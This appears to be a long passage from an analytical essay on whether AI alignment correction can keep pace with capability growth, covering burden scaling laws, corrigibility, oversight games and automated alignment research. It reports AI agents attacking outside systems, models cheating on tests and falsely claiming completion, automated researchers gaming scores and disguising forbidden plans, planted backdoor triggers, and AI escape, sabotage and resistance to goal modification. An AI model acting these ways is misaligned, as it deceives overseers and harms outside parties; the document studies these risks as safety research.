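Two incidents in 2026 give a rough measure of how long detection takes. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the 11–13 July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to its own agents, about nine days after the attack began. In August, OpenAI learned of access to an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, 44 to 74 days earlier.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time of AI time horizons at roughly four months, or a growth rate of g = 2.08 per year. Multiplying g by each delay τ gives gτ, which has to stay below 1 in the proportional model if μ = 1.

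| Delay | gτ |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, 9 days | 0.05 |
| Medicare portal, 44 to 74 days | 0.25 to 0.42 |
| Illustrative full correction, 6 months | 1.04 |

Both detection delays are below the limit. For the Medicare delay alone to reach it, μ would have to be between about 2.4 and 4. But detection is only the first part of correction. After OpenAI knows what happened, it has to find the cause and change how it trains or confines its agents. It paused some training in the months after the July attack while it worked on its safeguards. If the whole process took six months, gτ would be slightly above 1.

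The two incidents are also a poor sample because both were eventually discovered, and incidents that remain undiscovered may have much longer delays. An intrusion into an outside organisation has a victim who may notice it, but a gradual change in a model's aims may not. The delays therefore suggest how quickly a developer can find a conspicuous fault, and are probably too short as estimates of τ for drift in general.

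The value of g also depends on measuring capability by time horizons, and nobody has shown that deviation is amplified in step with them. A different scale of capability would change both g and μ, but not their product, which is the yearly growth rate of uncorrected deviation. Researchers could estimate this product by leaving a known fault uncorrected in a series of small models and measuring how quickly it grows. Until someone does, gτ = 1.04 shows only that today's pace could be near the ceiling if μ is around 1. With μ = 0.2, the same six-month delay would be safe up to g = 10.

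### Raising the ceiling

The ceiling argument assumes that the delay and the amount of feedback stay fixed while capability grows, but a believer in coupling can reply that both may improve. Shortening the delay from six months to one would raise the ceiling from g = 2 (doubling about every four months) to g = 12 (about every three weeks). If the delay always fell in proportion to the doubling time, gτ would stay constant and delay would set no ceiling, provided μgτ started below 1. Likewise, the data-rate theorem sets no ceiling if useful feedback grows at least as fast as g.

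The reply succeeds only if every slow step speeds up. Suppose a six-month correction takes five months of investigation, retraining and testing, then one month for people to decide whether to approve the change. Making the first part ten times as fast would cut the total to six weeks and raise the ceiling to 8. Making it instantaneous would raise the ceiling only to 12, because the month of approval would remain. People could shorten that month too, but they might then approve changes they had not understood.

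Growth can pass the ceiling without causing immediate disaster. A short period above it is less dangerous than a long one, and late correction is much better than none. Suppose capability grows a thousandfold at g = 2.5, which takes 33 months, and μ = 1. Without correction, an initial deviation would also grow a thousandfold. With a well-chosen correction that begins after six months and always lags by six months, it would grow about 47-fold, which may still be far too much.

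## How the cost of correction rises with capability

The minimal model leaves out the cost of fixing faults once the developer has found them. If this cost rises faster than the developer's budget, a correction process that kept up with early models will fall behind later ones, however short its delay.

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Jeremy Canale proposes measuring this cost separately for each kind of fault, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or compliance with harmful requests. He models the alignment burden of a risk as

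B(N) = aN^α

N is a proxy for capability, such as the number of parameters in a model. The constant a sets the level of the burden, and the exponent α sets how quickly it rises with N. If N grows tenfold, the burden grows about fourfold when α is 0.6, tenfold when α is 1 and about 16-fold when α is 1.2.

The burden could be measured as the number of failures that a fixed search finds, the training data or compute needed to reach a safety target, or the capability lost in reaching it. These measures can give different exponents. If the number of failures grows as N^0.8 and the work needed to fix each one grows as N^0.5, the total work grows as N^1.3.

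Whether the exponent α is too high depends on how fast the budget grows. If the budget grows as N^β, correction takes up a share of it that grows as N^(α−β), so the threshold is α = β. For a budget proportional to N, the threshold is 1. When developers increase training data in proportion to parameters, training compute grows roughly as N², so the threshold would be 2 if correction received a fixed share of that compute. If correction is limited by the time of a fixed group of experts, β is 0, and for any positive α it eventually needs more time than they have.

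### Headroom

Canale explores the consequences in a toy model. Headroom, H, is the share of the capability budget that accumulated corrections have not used up. In each cycle, the developer corrects a model of size N at a cost of B(N), and the model grows to (1 + g)N. The growth rate g is per correction cycle, not per year, so g = 1 means the model doubles each cycle.

Let φ be B(N)/N, the share of the budget that this cycle's corrections cost. The burden from earlier cycles is (1 − H)N and the new burden is φN. Dividing their sum by the new size gives the share in use after the cycle, and subtracting that from 1 gives

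H(t+1) = (H(t) + g − φ(t)) / (1 + g)

Suppose a model of size 100 carries 50 units of burden, the first cycle's corrections add 40, and the model doubles in size every cycle. After one cycle the burden is 90 and the size is 200, so headroom is 55 per cent. If α is 1.5, each doubling multiplies the cost of correction by 2.8. The second cycle's corrections add 113, for a burden of 203 and a size of 400. The third cycle's add 320, for a burden of 523 and a size of 800. By the fifth cycle the burden would be 3,988, more than the model's size of 3,200, so the developer couldn't make all the corrections.

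| Exponent α | Headroom after cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 | Cycle 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 63% | 72% | 79% | 84% |
| 1.0 | 55% | 58% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 55% | 49% | 35% | 11% | unaffordable |

Canale proves that these patterns hold whenever the growth rate is constant and positive. If α is below 1, headroom tends towards 100 per cent, provided the budget covers the early cycles. If α is exactly 1, every cycle uses the same share of the budget, c, and headroom settles at 1 − c/g, so it runs out if c is larger than g. If α is above 1, headroom runs out at every constant growth rate.

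When α is above 1, a developer can preserve headroom only by growing faster and faster. In the example with α = 1.5, keeping headroom at 50 per cent takes growth of 80 per cent in the first cycle, 107 per cent in the second and 459 per cent in the fifth. In continuous time, this is the equation for runaway capability growth, dA/dt = aA^p, with α in place of p. Canale does not predict such a runaway. Since resources are finite, the developer would have to stop growing or relax the safety target, unless the burden rose more slowly than assumed.

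### Why slow growth fails in the toy model

The toy model gives the opposite result to the ceiling claim, with faster growth leaving more headroom. When α = 1 and c = 0.4, headroom settles at 60 per cent if the AI model's capability doubles every cycle and at 20 per cent if it grows by half. If it grows by 30 per cent, the developer lacks the resources for the fourth round of corrections. Slow growth can fail even when α is low. With α = 0.5 and growth of 10 per cent per cycle, the developer lacks the resources for the second round, although an AI model that doubles in capability every cycle gains headroom throughout.

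This reversal occurs because the accounting treats burden as permanent and adds the full B(N) every cycle, even if the model has barely changed since the last one. A model of constant size therefore accumulates another 40 units of burden each cycle against a budget of 100, while growth dilutes the burden from earlier cycles.

Neither rule describes real training well. As Canale acknowledges, developers largely retrain larger models, so corrections to an old model don't use up room in its successor. One round of training can also fix a family of failures. In his experiments, training models to answer truthfully lowered their rate of risky answers about power and survival by an average of 16 percentage points, which suggests that the costs of different corrections don't simply add up.

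If no burden carries over, headroom is 1 − φ(N). In the example with α = 1.5, correction would need more than the whole budget once the model had grown 6.25-fold, whether that took a month or a decade. The same happens if each cycle uses only the difference between the burdens at the new and old sizes, because the differences add up to the burden at the current size. In both cases the threshold stays at α = 1, but fast growth no longer has an advantage.

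A product in constant use might still partly fit the toy model, since new attacks arrive whether or not its capability grows. A slow developer would have to deal with more attacks per unit of capability gained. But few fixes for these attacks are likely to take up capability permanently, so the toy model is weak evidence that fast growth makes correction easier to sustain.

### The fastest-growing risk decides

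A developer has to correct many risks at once, and their exponents may differ. Canale cites a preprint on one family of models that process images and text. Between the versions with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5 to 4.7 per cent, while visual sycophancy rose from 72.4 to 95.3 per cent. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), a separate study of 255 language models, found that clusters of AI-risk behaviours also followed different paths as training compute increased.

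Canale proves that the largest exponent among the corrected risks determines the long-run outcome. Suppose that correcting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) takes 30 per cent of the budget and has an exponent of 0.6, while correcting reward hacking (a system gaming its score) takes 1 per cent and has an exponent of 1.3. The long-run outcome therefore depends on the 1.3 exponent, even though the average weighted by budget share is 0.62, which looks safe.

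| Growth in N | Jailbreaks | Reward hacking | Total share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30% | 1% | 31% |
| 10-fold | 12% | 2% | 14% |
| 1,000-fold | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 0.1% | 63% | 63% |

The total falls until the model has grown about 200-fold, then rises. A developer who saw only the fall would conclude that safety takes fewer resources as the model grows. Canale's toy model has a similar case, in which the base exponent is 1 but one corrected risk has an exponent of 1.15. Headroom rises from 53 to 61 per cent over six doublings, then falls until the corrections needed in cycle 22 exceed the available resources.

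### Measuring the exponents

Canale knew of no earlier paper that had measured the burden directly against model size, so he made two initial attempts. He published his analysis plan for each before looking at the results.

The first reuses data from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), in which Howe, McKenzie and colleagues trained classifiers from the Pythia family of language models to resist attacks. An automated search added a short string of text to an input, such as a spam email, to make the classifier mislabel it. The team then trained the classifier on a mix of attacked and ordinary examples and repeated the process. Canale calculated how much compute classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, needed before attacks on the spam task succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time.

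The compute needed grew as N^0.60, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.42 to 0.78. As a share of pretraining compute, it fell from about 0.3 per cent for the smallest model to 0.03 per cent for the largest. Larger models needed fewer rounds of training, but each round took more compute.

The result has important weaknesses. The smallest model trained for up to 60 rounds and the largest for only five, and the attacks they trained against strengthened at different speeds. These differences probably make the exponent look lower than it is. The four smallest models had the same number of rounds, but the interval for the exponent among them is −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to be conclusive.

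The tests also used the same attack strength for every model size. Howe and colleagues found that if attacker and defender both double their compute, the attacker gains at every model size they studied. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and they think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues. But if larger models attract attackers with more compute, the defender's burden will rise faster than it does in tests against a fixed attack.

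For the second study, Canale trained the models himself. He used seven sizes of Qwen2.5, an open family of language models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. He froze each model's own parameters and trained a small add-on to correct one fault. He measured the burden as the number of training examples needed for the fault rate to reach its target and stay there at the next check, without the model losing more than two points on a test of general knowledge. Because the compute per example is proportional to model size, the exponent for compute is the exponent for examples plus one.

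The targets allowed false answers to at most 10 per cent of questions that invite common misconceptions, and risky answers to at most 5 per cent of questions about dispositions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. For sycophancy, the model could match a fictional user's stated view at most 55 per cent of the time. Canale classified a risk as one where "scaling helps" only if its whole interval, widened to account for multiple analyses, lay below 0.9.

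| Fault corrected | Exponent α | 95% interval | Widened interval | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling under attack (Pythia) | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.30 to 0.89 | scaling helps |
| False answers (Qwen2.5) | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 | −0.58 to 0.33 | scaling helps |
| Risky dispositions (Qwen2.5) | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.65 | scaling helps |
| Sycophancy (Qwen2.5, with two added runs) | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 | 0.52 to 1.15 | undetermined |

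The planned runs gave an exponent of 0.89 for sycophancy, with a widened interval of 0.52 to 1.27. Much of the apparent rise at 72 billion parameters came from a single run that needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples. When Canale added two more runs at that size, each needed only 128 to 256.

Before correction, the smallest Qwen2.5 model matched the user's view 61 per cent of the time and the largest 96 per cent. But correcting the largest model usually took no more examples than correcting the smaller ones. A fault can therefore become more common as models grow without becoming much harder to remove, so the rate of misbehaviour is a poor measure of the burden of correction.

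These figures count only training compute, which leaves out much of the work of correction. They exclude discovering a fault and checking the results, and checking took between 45 and 71 per cent of the computing time for models with at least 3 billion parameters. All the questions had two possible answers, so the models may partly have learned the format.

### Small models as a guide to large ones

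A power law fitted to small models can seriously underestimate the burden of large ones. When several risks have different growth exponents, the exponent of the total burden is their average, weighted by each risk's current share of that burden. The fastest-growing risk makes up more of the total as models grow, so this average rises. Canale proves that the fitted power law is then too low at every larger size.

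In the example of jailbreaks and reward hacking, a fit to the first tenfold growth gives an exponent of 0.65. Extrapolating that fit to millionfold growth predicts that correction will take about 0.26 per cent of the budget. The actual share is 63 per cent, nearly 250 times as much.

The Qwen2.5 results may have this problem. Canale fitted curves as well as straight lines, and at 72 billion parameters the local exponent was 1.15 for false answers and 0.99 for risky dispositions. Both estimates are uncertain, with intervals of 0.04 to 2.34 and 0.63 to 1.33, and he did not plan this analysis in advance. When he left out the models below 7 billion parameters, the exponents were 0.63 and 0.59, higher than for the whole range but still below 1. Most of the measured advantage of scale comes from the smaller models, and at the top of the range the burden may already be growing as fast as the model.

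The result for truthfulness also depends on the target. The smallest untrained model gave false answers 53 per cent of the time and the largest 12 per cent, so the largest was already close to the goal of 10 per cent. When Canale instead measured how much training it took to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and its interval widened to between 0.10 and 1.00. With this target, the result no longer shows that larger models need less training to correct relative to their size.

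He repeated both tests on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters and found exponents of −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for risky dispositions. The result for false answers held up in further checks, but the one for risky dispositions depended on the smallest model, which never reached its target because it lost too much general knowledge during correction. Without that model, the exponent for risky dispositions was 0.85, with an interval of 0.52 to 1.20.

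A fit to small models could also overestimate the burden if some faults disappear, or stop becoming more common, in larger models. Canale makes no claim about current frontier models, and nobody outside his project appears to have repeated his measurements. Repeating them would be cheap, since the computing for the whole project cost about $360.

### Failures that never enter the bill

A developer uses its capacity for correction only on faults that someone has found, so it may have plenty to spare while deviation rises unnoticed.

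Canale tested a simple case by planting a behaviour in five Qwen2.5 models that was meant to appear only when a prompt contained a trigger. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. When it didn't, up to 4,096 examples removed it from only one of the five models. The behaviour was in a frozen add-on that the safety training could counteract but not change, so it may have been unusually persistent. Even so, the gap between the two conditions shows that we can learn little about unknown faults from an exponent for known ones.

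In his toy model, deception is never detected and grows faster than the other risks. As the model grows from a size of 384 to one million, the share of new failures that developers find and correct falls from 90 to 48 per cent. The developers' tests show 100 per cent throughout, because they count only detected failures. An audit that uncovers four-fifths of the hidden failures would put the final share at 53 per cent, which is much closer but still too high.

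This decline follows from the growth rate that Canale chose for deception. If deception grew only as fast as reward hacking, the true share would settle at two-thirds. Finding more of the hidden failures would improve safety but also add to the work of correction, and it might raise the largest exponent among the corrected risks.

Some failures go undetected only because they are rare. Anthropic has reported that the risk from the most dangerous queries follows a power law as the number of queries rises, so developers can use a small test to forecast whether a failure will appear among far more users. This works only if someone can recognise the failure when they see it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that people who oversee a system smarter than themselves have no reliable ground truth, because its actions may be too complex for them to understand and its faults too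 subtle to catch. If so, the undetected part of the correction burden could grow with the capability gap between the overseers and the system.

### Evidence that points the other way

Other groups measured different things and got less encouraging results. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports no consistent relationship between size and safety, and finds that larger models are more vulnerable to attack in most of the open-source families it covers. This doesn't contradict Canale's exponents, because developers may have given the larger models too little safety training. A model's vulnerability after an unknown amount of training is weak evidence of how much would have been enough.

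Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) present a more direct challenge in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They found that when developers train an aligned model further, it tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. This tendency is stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. They suggest that because pretraining uses far more data than alignment, a small amount of further training weakens the effects of the alignment data much more than those of the pretraining data.

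Canale measured how much correction it takes to reach a target once, but not how much it takes to stay there. In a loop where models keep training on new tasks, developers may have to repeat the correction, and more often for larger models. If the number of repeats grew as N^0.6, the exponent for risky dispositions would rise from 0.48 to 1.08, above the threshold. Ji and colleagues don't estimate an exponent for repeats, so this only illustrates how both sets of results could be right.

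### When better methods arrive

An exponent is specific to a method as well as a risk. When Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against random strings of text instead of optimised attacks, models of every size missed Canale's target against the stronger attack, so he could not calculate an exponent for that method.

A better training method can also keep safety from worsening as models grow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares two ways of training Qwen3 models on pairs of better and worse answers. With the standard method, safety deteriorated sharply between 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. With a staged curriculum, the rate of harmful responses to unfamiliar requests stayed between 2 and 8 per cent at all three sizes tested. The curriculum's advantage grew from 1.6 to 29 percentage points, though the comparison rests on a single run at each size.

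Developers can also intervene during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic data about well-behaved AI at this stage improved alignment with only a marginal effect on general capability. AI systems may also help find such methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that AI-proposed training methods significantly reduced ten kinds of failure while largely preserving capability. None of these results gives a scaling exponent for its method at frontier scale.

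A method that lowers the constant a but leaves α above 1 only delays the budget problem. If α is 1.2, halving a lets the model grow 32-fold before correction returns to its earlier share of the budget. If α is 1.5, the model can grow only fourfold. Lowering α below 1 would solve the budget problem for that risk at any size.

Speed matters again if better methods arrive at their own pace. Let g once more be the growth rate per year, and suppose research reduces the cost of correction by a proportion m per year in continuous terms. When α is above 1, the share of the budget that correction needs stays bounded only if

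g ≤ m / (α − 1)

If research halves the cost every two years, m is 0.35. The ceiling on g is then about 1.7 with α = 1.2, or a doubling of N every five months, and 0.69 with α = 1.5, or one doubling a year. If research on correction speeds up in proportion to g, this ceiling no longer applies, provided m is at least (α − 1)g at the start. The outcome then depends on how strongly capability gains improve the methods of correction, which is a form of coupling. If α is below 1 for every risk that matters, the budget sets no ceiling even if the methods never improve.

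## Using AI systems to correct AI systems

The main hope for strong coupling is that AI systems will do much of the correction, and get better at it as they become more capable. A system might help repair its own faults, or developers might use one system to study and correct another.

### Systems that help with their own correction

In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) argued that a corrigible system will help to remove its own remaining errors. He calls a system corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right system, fix their mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in control of it. Shutting down when someone presses the off switch is only a small part of this.

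Christiano argues that an agent designing a successor generally prefers one that shares its own preferences. If the agent has a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, it passes the distortion on, and later agents may add to it. A corrigible agent instead wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. Many imperfect starting points therefore lead towards the same result, and Christiano calls this range a basin of attraction. He pictures such systems walking along the bottom of a ravine, while others picture them on a balance beam.

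For example, if each generation removes half of the deviation it inherits and adds 0.1 of its own, a series that starts at 0.8 goes to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.28, while one that starts at zero goes to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.18. Both approach 0.2. Correction here happens per generation, not per year, so it would be part of κ in the minimal model.

Christiano accepts, however, that some small changes would push an agent out of the basin, and that his argument holds only while drift is too small to destroy corrigibility itself. Similarly, a phone manufacturer can repair a bad software update with the next one, unless the bad one broke the program that installs updates.

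Some critics think corrigibility is unnatural. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued that almost all systems will protect their goals from modification, and Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues made a similar claim about rational agents. An agent that lets people change its goals will usually achieve less of what it currently wants. Christiano replies that this doesn't apply to an agent that acts on its overseer's current preferences, because the overseer prefers to be able to change it. Such an agent also wouldn't need a detailed understanding of human values, because it is fairly easy to predict that people object to being misled, and a smarter agent should find it easier. He concedes that corrigibility is fragile in an agent that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it shares with the overseer, because a slight difference between their goals would make them adversaries.

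Others think corrigibility is unstable. Yudkowsky warned that a system might seem corrigible while it is weaker than people, then behave in extreme ways when it is smarter and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano expects corrigibility to shape how the system reasons, rather than being a rule the system could reconsider. But a system that keeps learning might also come to care about something else and make a small exception to its corrigibility to protect that. Nobody can measure corrigibility directly, so training could miss the exception. Soares's asymmetry applies here too, since failed predictions correct a system's beliefs but not its aims.

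Christiano grants that learned corrigibility doesn't protect against failures in the learning itself, and he describes his argument as informal. In the self-training experiments described earlier, Liu and colleagues' models lost much of their tendency to refuse harmful requests, so trained safety behaviour doesn't automatically repair itself. But nobody had trained those models to seek correction, so the experiments didn't test Christiano's basin argument.

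### Two feedback loops

The coupling claim doesn't require AI systems to repair themselves. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith describes a capability loop, which is recursive self-improvement, and a safety loop. In the safety loop, people take AI systems that are already safe and use them to improve methods of alignment, risk assessment and restraint. The better methods then give them safe access to more capable systems. The work includes alignment research, securing computers against rogue AI, and helping rival developers verify an agreement.

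Carlsmith defines a developer's capability frontier as the most capable AI it has built, and its safety range as the most capable AI it could handle safely. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop by expanding the safety range fast enough to keep the frontier within it. When it can't, it has to restrain the frontier.

Suppose the frontier doubles every four months and the safety range every six, with the safety range starting 50 per cent above the frontier. The frontier catches up after about seven months. A four-month halt would then let the safety range grow by another 59 per cent, enough for eight more months of progress before the next halt. A developer that repeated this cycle would spend a third of its time halted. If both doubled every four months, it would never have to halt. The example overstates the benefit of halts because, as Carlsmith notes, holding back capability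 also keeps more capable AI labour out of the safety loop.

One commenter objected that every developer has its own frontier and safety range, and that survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had simplified on purpose. The objection implies that coupling at one company has a limited effect, because a careful developer's correction does nothing for a competitor's systems unless the competitor adopts it.

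### Whether the safety loop starts in time

Some people doubt that there can be a safety loop comparable to the capability loop. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think people should first enhance human intelligence and then have the enhanced people solve alignment. On views like this, AI labour will be either unhelpful or unsafe until people have made radical progress without it. An AI system able to do the necessary research might also be able to disempower humanity, so developers would have to solve much of the alignment problem before they could use it.

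Carlsmith answers that there may be a "sweet spot" where AI systems can greatly improve safety work but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people take. Better security could widen it. He isn't sure that it exists or that developers would stay in it long enough to benefit. How long they stay depends partly on how fast capability grows. If the sweet spot covers a fourfold rise in capability, a developer passes through it in eight months when capability doubles every four months, but in two months when it doubles every month. Beyond the sweet spot, people would have to rely on AI systems choosing not to take power.

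AI systems may also become skilled at capability research before they become skilled at alignment research. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic now attributes 90 per cent of its code to Claude models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR recently estimated that AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic about 1.9-fold, and potentially up to threefold. None of these figures measures how much AI speeds up alignment research in particular. If AI accelerated capability research a year before it accelerated alignment research, and capability doubled every four months, capability would grow eightfold in that year.

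Carlsmith treats this delay as a serious practical concern, along with the possibility that companies will spend too little on safety. But he points out that alignment researchers can use the same coding and engineering tools as everyone else. Developers also have some control over the balance between model development and safety work. When Anthropic postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, it moved dozens of employees from model development to security, monitoring and safeguards, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

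### Research that people can't check

Even if AI systems acquire both kinds of skill at once, people may find the systems' alignment work harder to check than their capability work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why. In capability research, developers can train a model, measure its performance and adjust the training. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would do serious harm in the world, and they can't safely deploy it to find out. They have to use substitutes, such as tests for honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the real system. People often get these judgements wrong, and experts disagree about them.

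This weakens coupling even if AI is equally good at the routine parts of both fields. Suppose judgement takes up 20 per cent of the time in capability research and 60 per cent in alignment research. If AI does everything else ten times as fast, capability research becomes 3.6 times as fast and alignment research only 1.6 times.

Handing the judgement to AI systems as well creates another problem, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't expect. In one of Bowkis and colleagues' examples, an AI system doing research puts the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for hidden scheming, which reveals the test to the model being tested. Reviewers might know to look for that leak, but not for subtler ones.

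Correct studies can still support a false conclusion if they share a weakness. Suppose an unsafe model has a 50 per cent chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, it passes all ten about one time in a thousand. But if all ten rest on one assumption, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the assumption is wrong and lets the model pass every test, it passes all ten about one time in ten. Ten more tests of the same kind would barely change that. Copies of the same AI system are especially likely to share such assumptions because they have the same training.

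All of this could happen even if the AI systems doing the research aren't sabotaging it. Carlsmith adds that power-seeking systems might sabotage the work while continuing to do good capability research. Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside and still conclude that an automated programme could convince people that a dangerous system is safe. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the error, but here a developer might deploy the system before that happens.

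When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. These figures show that AI systems are unreliable researchers today, but people can still catch many errors of this kind fairly easily.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. Developers could train AI systems on related tasks that people can check, and hope the skill carries over, or they could break hard judgements into easier ones. The second approach is a form of scalable oversight. It helps only if the smaller questions really are easier, and existing methods don't cover how to recombine answers whose errors are related.

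### Overseeing a stronger system

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well a weaker AI system can oversee a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They then gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two ratings predicts who wins:

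overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

Equal ratings give the overseer an even chance. A player 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or about 9 per cent.

The 400-point gap in the study's main result is a difference in general ability, not in skill at the games. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models. With a 400-point gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. How much the gap matters for oversight depends on how general ability translates into skill in each role.

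| Game | Overseer's task | Role that gains more from general ability | Overseer's success, 400 points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Overseer | 9.4% |

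Although much higher than the other results, Debate's 51.7 per cent is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judge, and stronger judges were more accurate. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won more often mainly because they were better at writing sabotaged programs that worked. Among programs that worked, their sabotage was no harder to spot than that of weaker opponents.

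These success rates already allow for help from intermediate systems. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. In a hypothetical game, each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role, and the overseer has a 200-point advantage over an equally able opponent. If the final opponent is 500 points ahead in general ability, the formula gives the overseer a 15 per cent chance of success with one step, 18 per cent with two and 16 per cent with three. If the overseer's advantage were 1,000 points and the final opponent were 1,000 points ahead in general ability, the overseer's chance would rise from 50 per cent with one step to 95 per cent with five. Nested oversight is therefore most useful when the overseer already has an advantage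 in the task.

The study doesn't estimate the chance that people will lose control of real AI. Its opponents were told to deceive, the games were simple, and the figures for nested oversight assume that one step's result doesn't affect the next. Developers might also keep the gap well below 400 points, which would improve the overseer's chances.

However, keeping the gap small may require slower growth. If it takes six months to establish that a model is trustworthy enough to oversee others, each overseer will be at least six months of progress behind the newest system. Faster growth widens that gap unless AI also shortens the checks. Speed would matter less if each handover from one generation to the next carried a fixed risk of failure. With a 10 per cent chance of losing control at every handover, the chance of still being in control falls to half after about 6.6 handovers, whether they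 take six years or six months.

### Automated alignment researchers

Experiments with automated research have been more encouraging. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested a wider range of problems. It targeted ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, mostly in small open models (two to seven billion parameters). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour and shared the result with the others. The copies could not use a stronger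 model's answers as training data.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They combined several tests for each failure with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

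The automated researchers reduced all ten failures, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They reduced the failures in almost all comparisons made with Petri, an automated auditing tool that tests a model in longer, adversarial conversations.

The automated researchers did better than people, but less decisively than the averages suggest. Twenty-eight human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, taking up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while human proposals averaged 20 per cent. But the best automated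 method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one, according to Anthropic.

The people also submitted their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods and kept the best. Some of that advantage is luck, because the highest of 150 noisy scores tends to overstate how good the method is. Chen and colleagues therefore see the comparison as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, AI searches for methods and people refine them. This arrangement could still add a great deal of correction, because an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

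A takeoff would require AI systems to correct successors more capable than themselves. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the gap on a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8 reached 72 per cent after Anthropic's full alignment training.

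Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index against 158. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, two points correspond to about a 36 per cent improvement in algorithmic efficiency. Sonnet 5 was also optimising its results on audits run with Petri, the tool that produced the final score, so the 65 per cent figure may overstate how well the correction would work elsewhere.

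Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. That matters because Ji and colleagues found that further training tends to return models to their earlier behaviour. The method also needs a test for every failure, so it can't target failures that nobody has recognised or that are too rare to measure.

Slow trials could also become a problem. Half-hour training runs let the agents try many ideas in two days, but some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each trial took three days, 150 trials by five agents would take three months. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Developers could run more agents in parallel, but the agents would still have to wait for earlier results before trying each new idea.

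The automated researchers also cheated. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, the agent copied a test's format into its training data, disguised a forbidden plan, or did both. No cheating attempt became a reported method, but the monitor may have missed some cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

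### Better behaviour, less visible reasoning

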